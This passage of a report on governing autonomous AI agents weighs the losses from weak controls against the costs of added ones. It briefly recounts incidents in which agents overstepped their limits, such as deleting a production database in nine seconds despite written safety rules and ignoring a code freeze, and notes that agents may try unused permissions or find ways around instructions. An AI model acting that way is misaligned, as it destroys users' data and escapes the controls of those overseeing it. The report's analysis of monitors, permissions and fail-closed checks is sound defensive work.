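*The CASE Framework* cites industry surveys in which about one company in five has a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Whether governance counts as mature is a judgment, and readers cannot tell from the figure which controls the other four have.

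### What organisations lose

Excess permissions contributed to the Replit, PocketOS and AWS incidents. A credential with unnecessary rights can seem harmless for years if the people and scripts that use it only do one job. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may try the unused rights. Better settings help most with this kind of loss. They would have helped at AWS and might have helped at the lender whose credit agents received full service accounts.

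Organisations can also lose the ability to trace an action to its source. Railway's system handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script, because both present a token. Separate credentials for agents would show which program acted, but not why. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a harmful action might result from a bad choice by the model, a manipulated tool description or a compromised software component. To tell these causes apart, an organisation has to record which versions of the model, tools and software were in use at the time.

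Late detection matters most when an action is fast and hard to undo. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but the agent had needed only nine seconds to carry it out, so a faster alarm would not have helped. The organisation needs a control that either acts before the deletion takes effect or makes it reversible.

False assurance is harder to notice because the control appears to exist. Lemkin's code freeze and PocketOS's safety rules were only text. PocketOS also had backups, but Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. AWS's interview report advises organisations to set security limits outside the agent, because the agent may misinterpret instructions or find a way around them.

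Monitoring systems can mislead their operators too. Oswal and Cadeddu attribute the failure of the component that checked nothing for fifty days to a general design mistake. The component was considered to be working as long as it reported no errors, and a disconnected component reports none. They found the same mistake in a set of alerts that no program was evaluating. An organisation can guard against this by regularly sending a request that the control should refuse and checking that it does.

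*CAGE-1* also distinguishes evidence of compliance from control. A company may have logs, dashboards and records of human review but still be unable to show that an agent cannot send a $75,000 payment without human approval. The paper is a proposal by a single author and reports no trials, but the distinction fits the incidents. PocketOS could produce the written rules that its agent had broken, but those rules had not protected the database.

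Finally, stretched controls waste staff time. People answer approval prompts they nearly always accept, or wait a month for permission to run a short experiment. Once some teams stop asking for permission, the organisation loses track of their agents. Boston University's chief information officer estimates that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some of them outside the systems the university provides.

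### What added controls cost

New controls also take time. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, an agent can act only after a network request, a policy decision and a log entry. The log is a particular problem because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so requests have to queue if the system signs every entry before letting the action proceed. Signing entries afterwards is faster, but for a short time someone could alter the record without leaving a trace. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat the choice as a matter of security as well as speed.

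Someone has to install and maintain each control. In one system, every agent needs a sidecar to prove its identity, a small program that runs beside the agent and renews its credentials. The system's developers call this the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met. An agent with their controls takes several times as much code as one without, but most of that code is reusable, and the tenth agent takes a small fraction of the effort of the first. *The CASE Framework* reports, from experience of running agent platforms, that emergency controls such as overrides, rollback and circuit breakers stayed useful only when staff tested them on a schedule.

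People may undo a control that gets in their way. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, not the live one. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, users who understood the reasons for the change still found it annoying. One suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would recreate the arrangement that exposed Lemkin's data.

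Adding controls also adds rules that can conflict. A privacy rule might require a company to erase a customer's record at once, while an undo rule requires keeping it for 48 hours. Checking each action can also conflict with privacy, because the checking system has to receive details of the action. To decide whether an agent may email a customer, it might need the address and part of the message. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that refusing unknown actions by default does not limit how much data the checking system receives. If someone exposes an extra field to it, no request fails and nobody gets a warning.

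Some organisations reduce these losses by matching controls to risk. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, asks whether a proposed use of AI involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines the risk level and the controls, so low-risk projects do not need every control.

A control can also stop legitimate work when it breaks. A check fails closed if it refuses everything while it is down, and fails open if it lets everything through. Oswal and Cadeddu prefer failing closed, because a check that fails open protects an organisation only while nothing is wrong. When checks fail closed, however, a fault in the checking system stops every agent that depends on it, so that system has to be as reliable as the most critical work it controls.

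The problem grows with each check that an action has to pass. A check that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If an agent needs five such checks, all of which fail closed and break down independently, it can act only this much of the time:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The agent would be unable to act for about 44 hours a year. An organisation could reduce the disruption by letting agents keep reading non-sensitive records during an outage, while refusing payments and deletions until the checks are working again.
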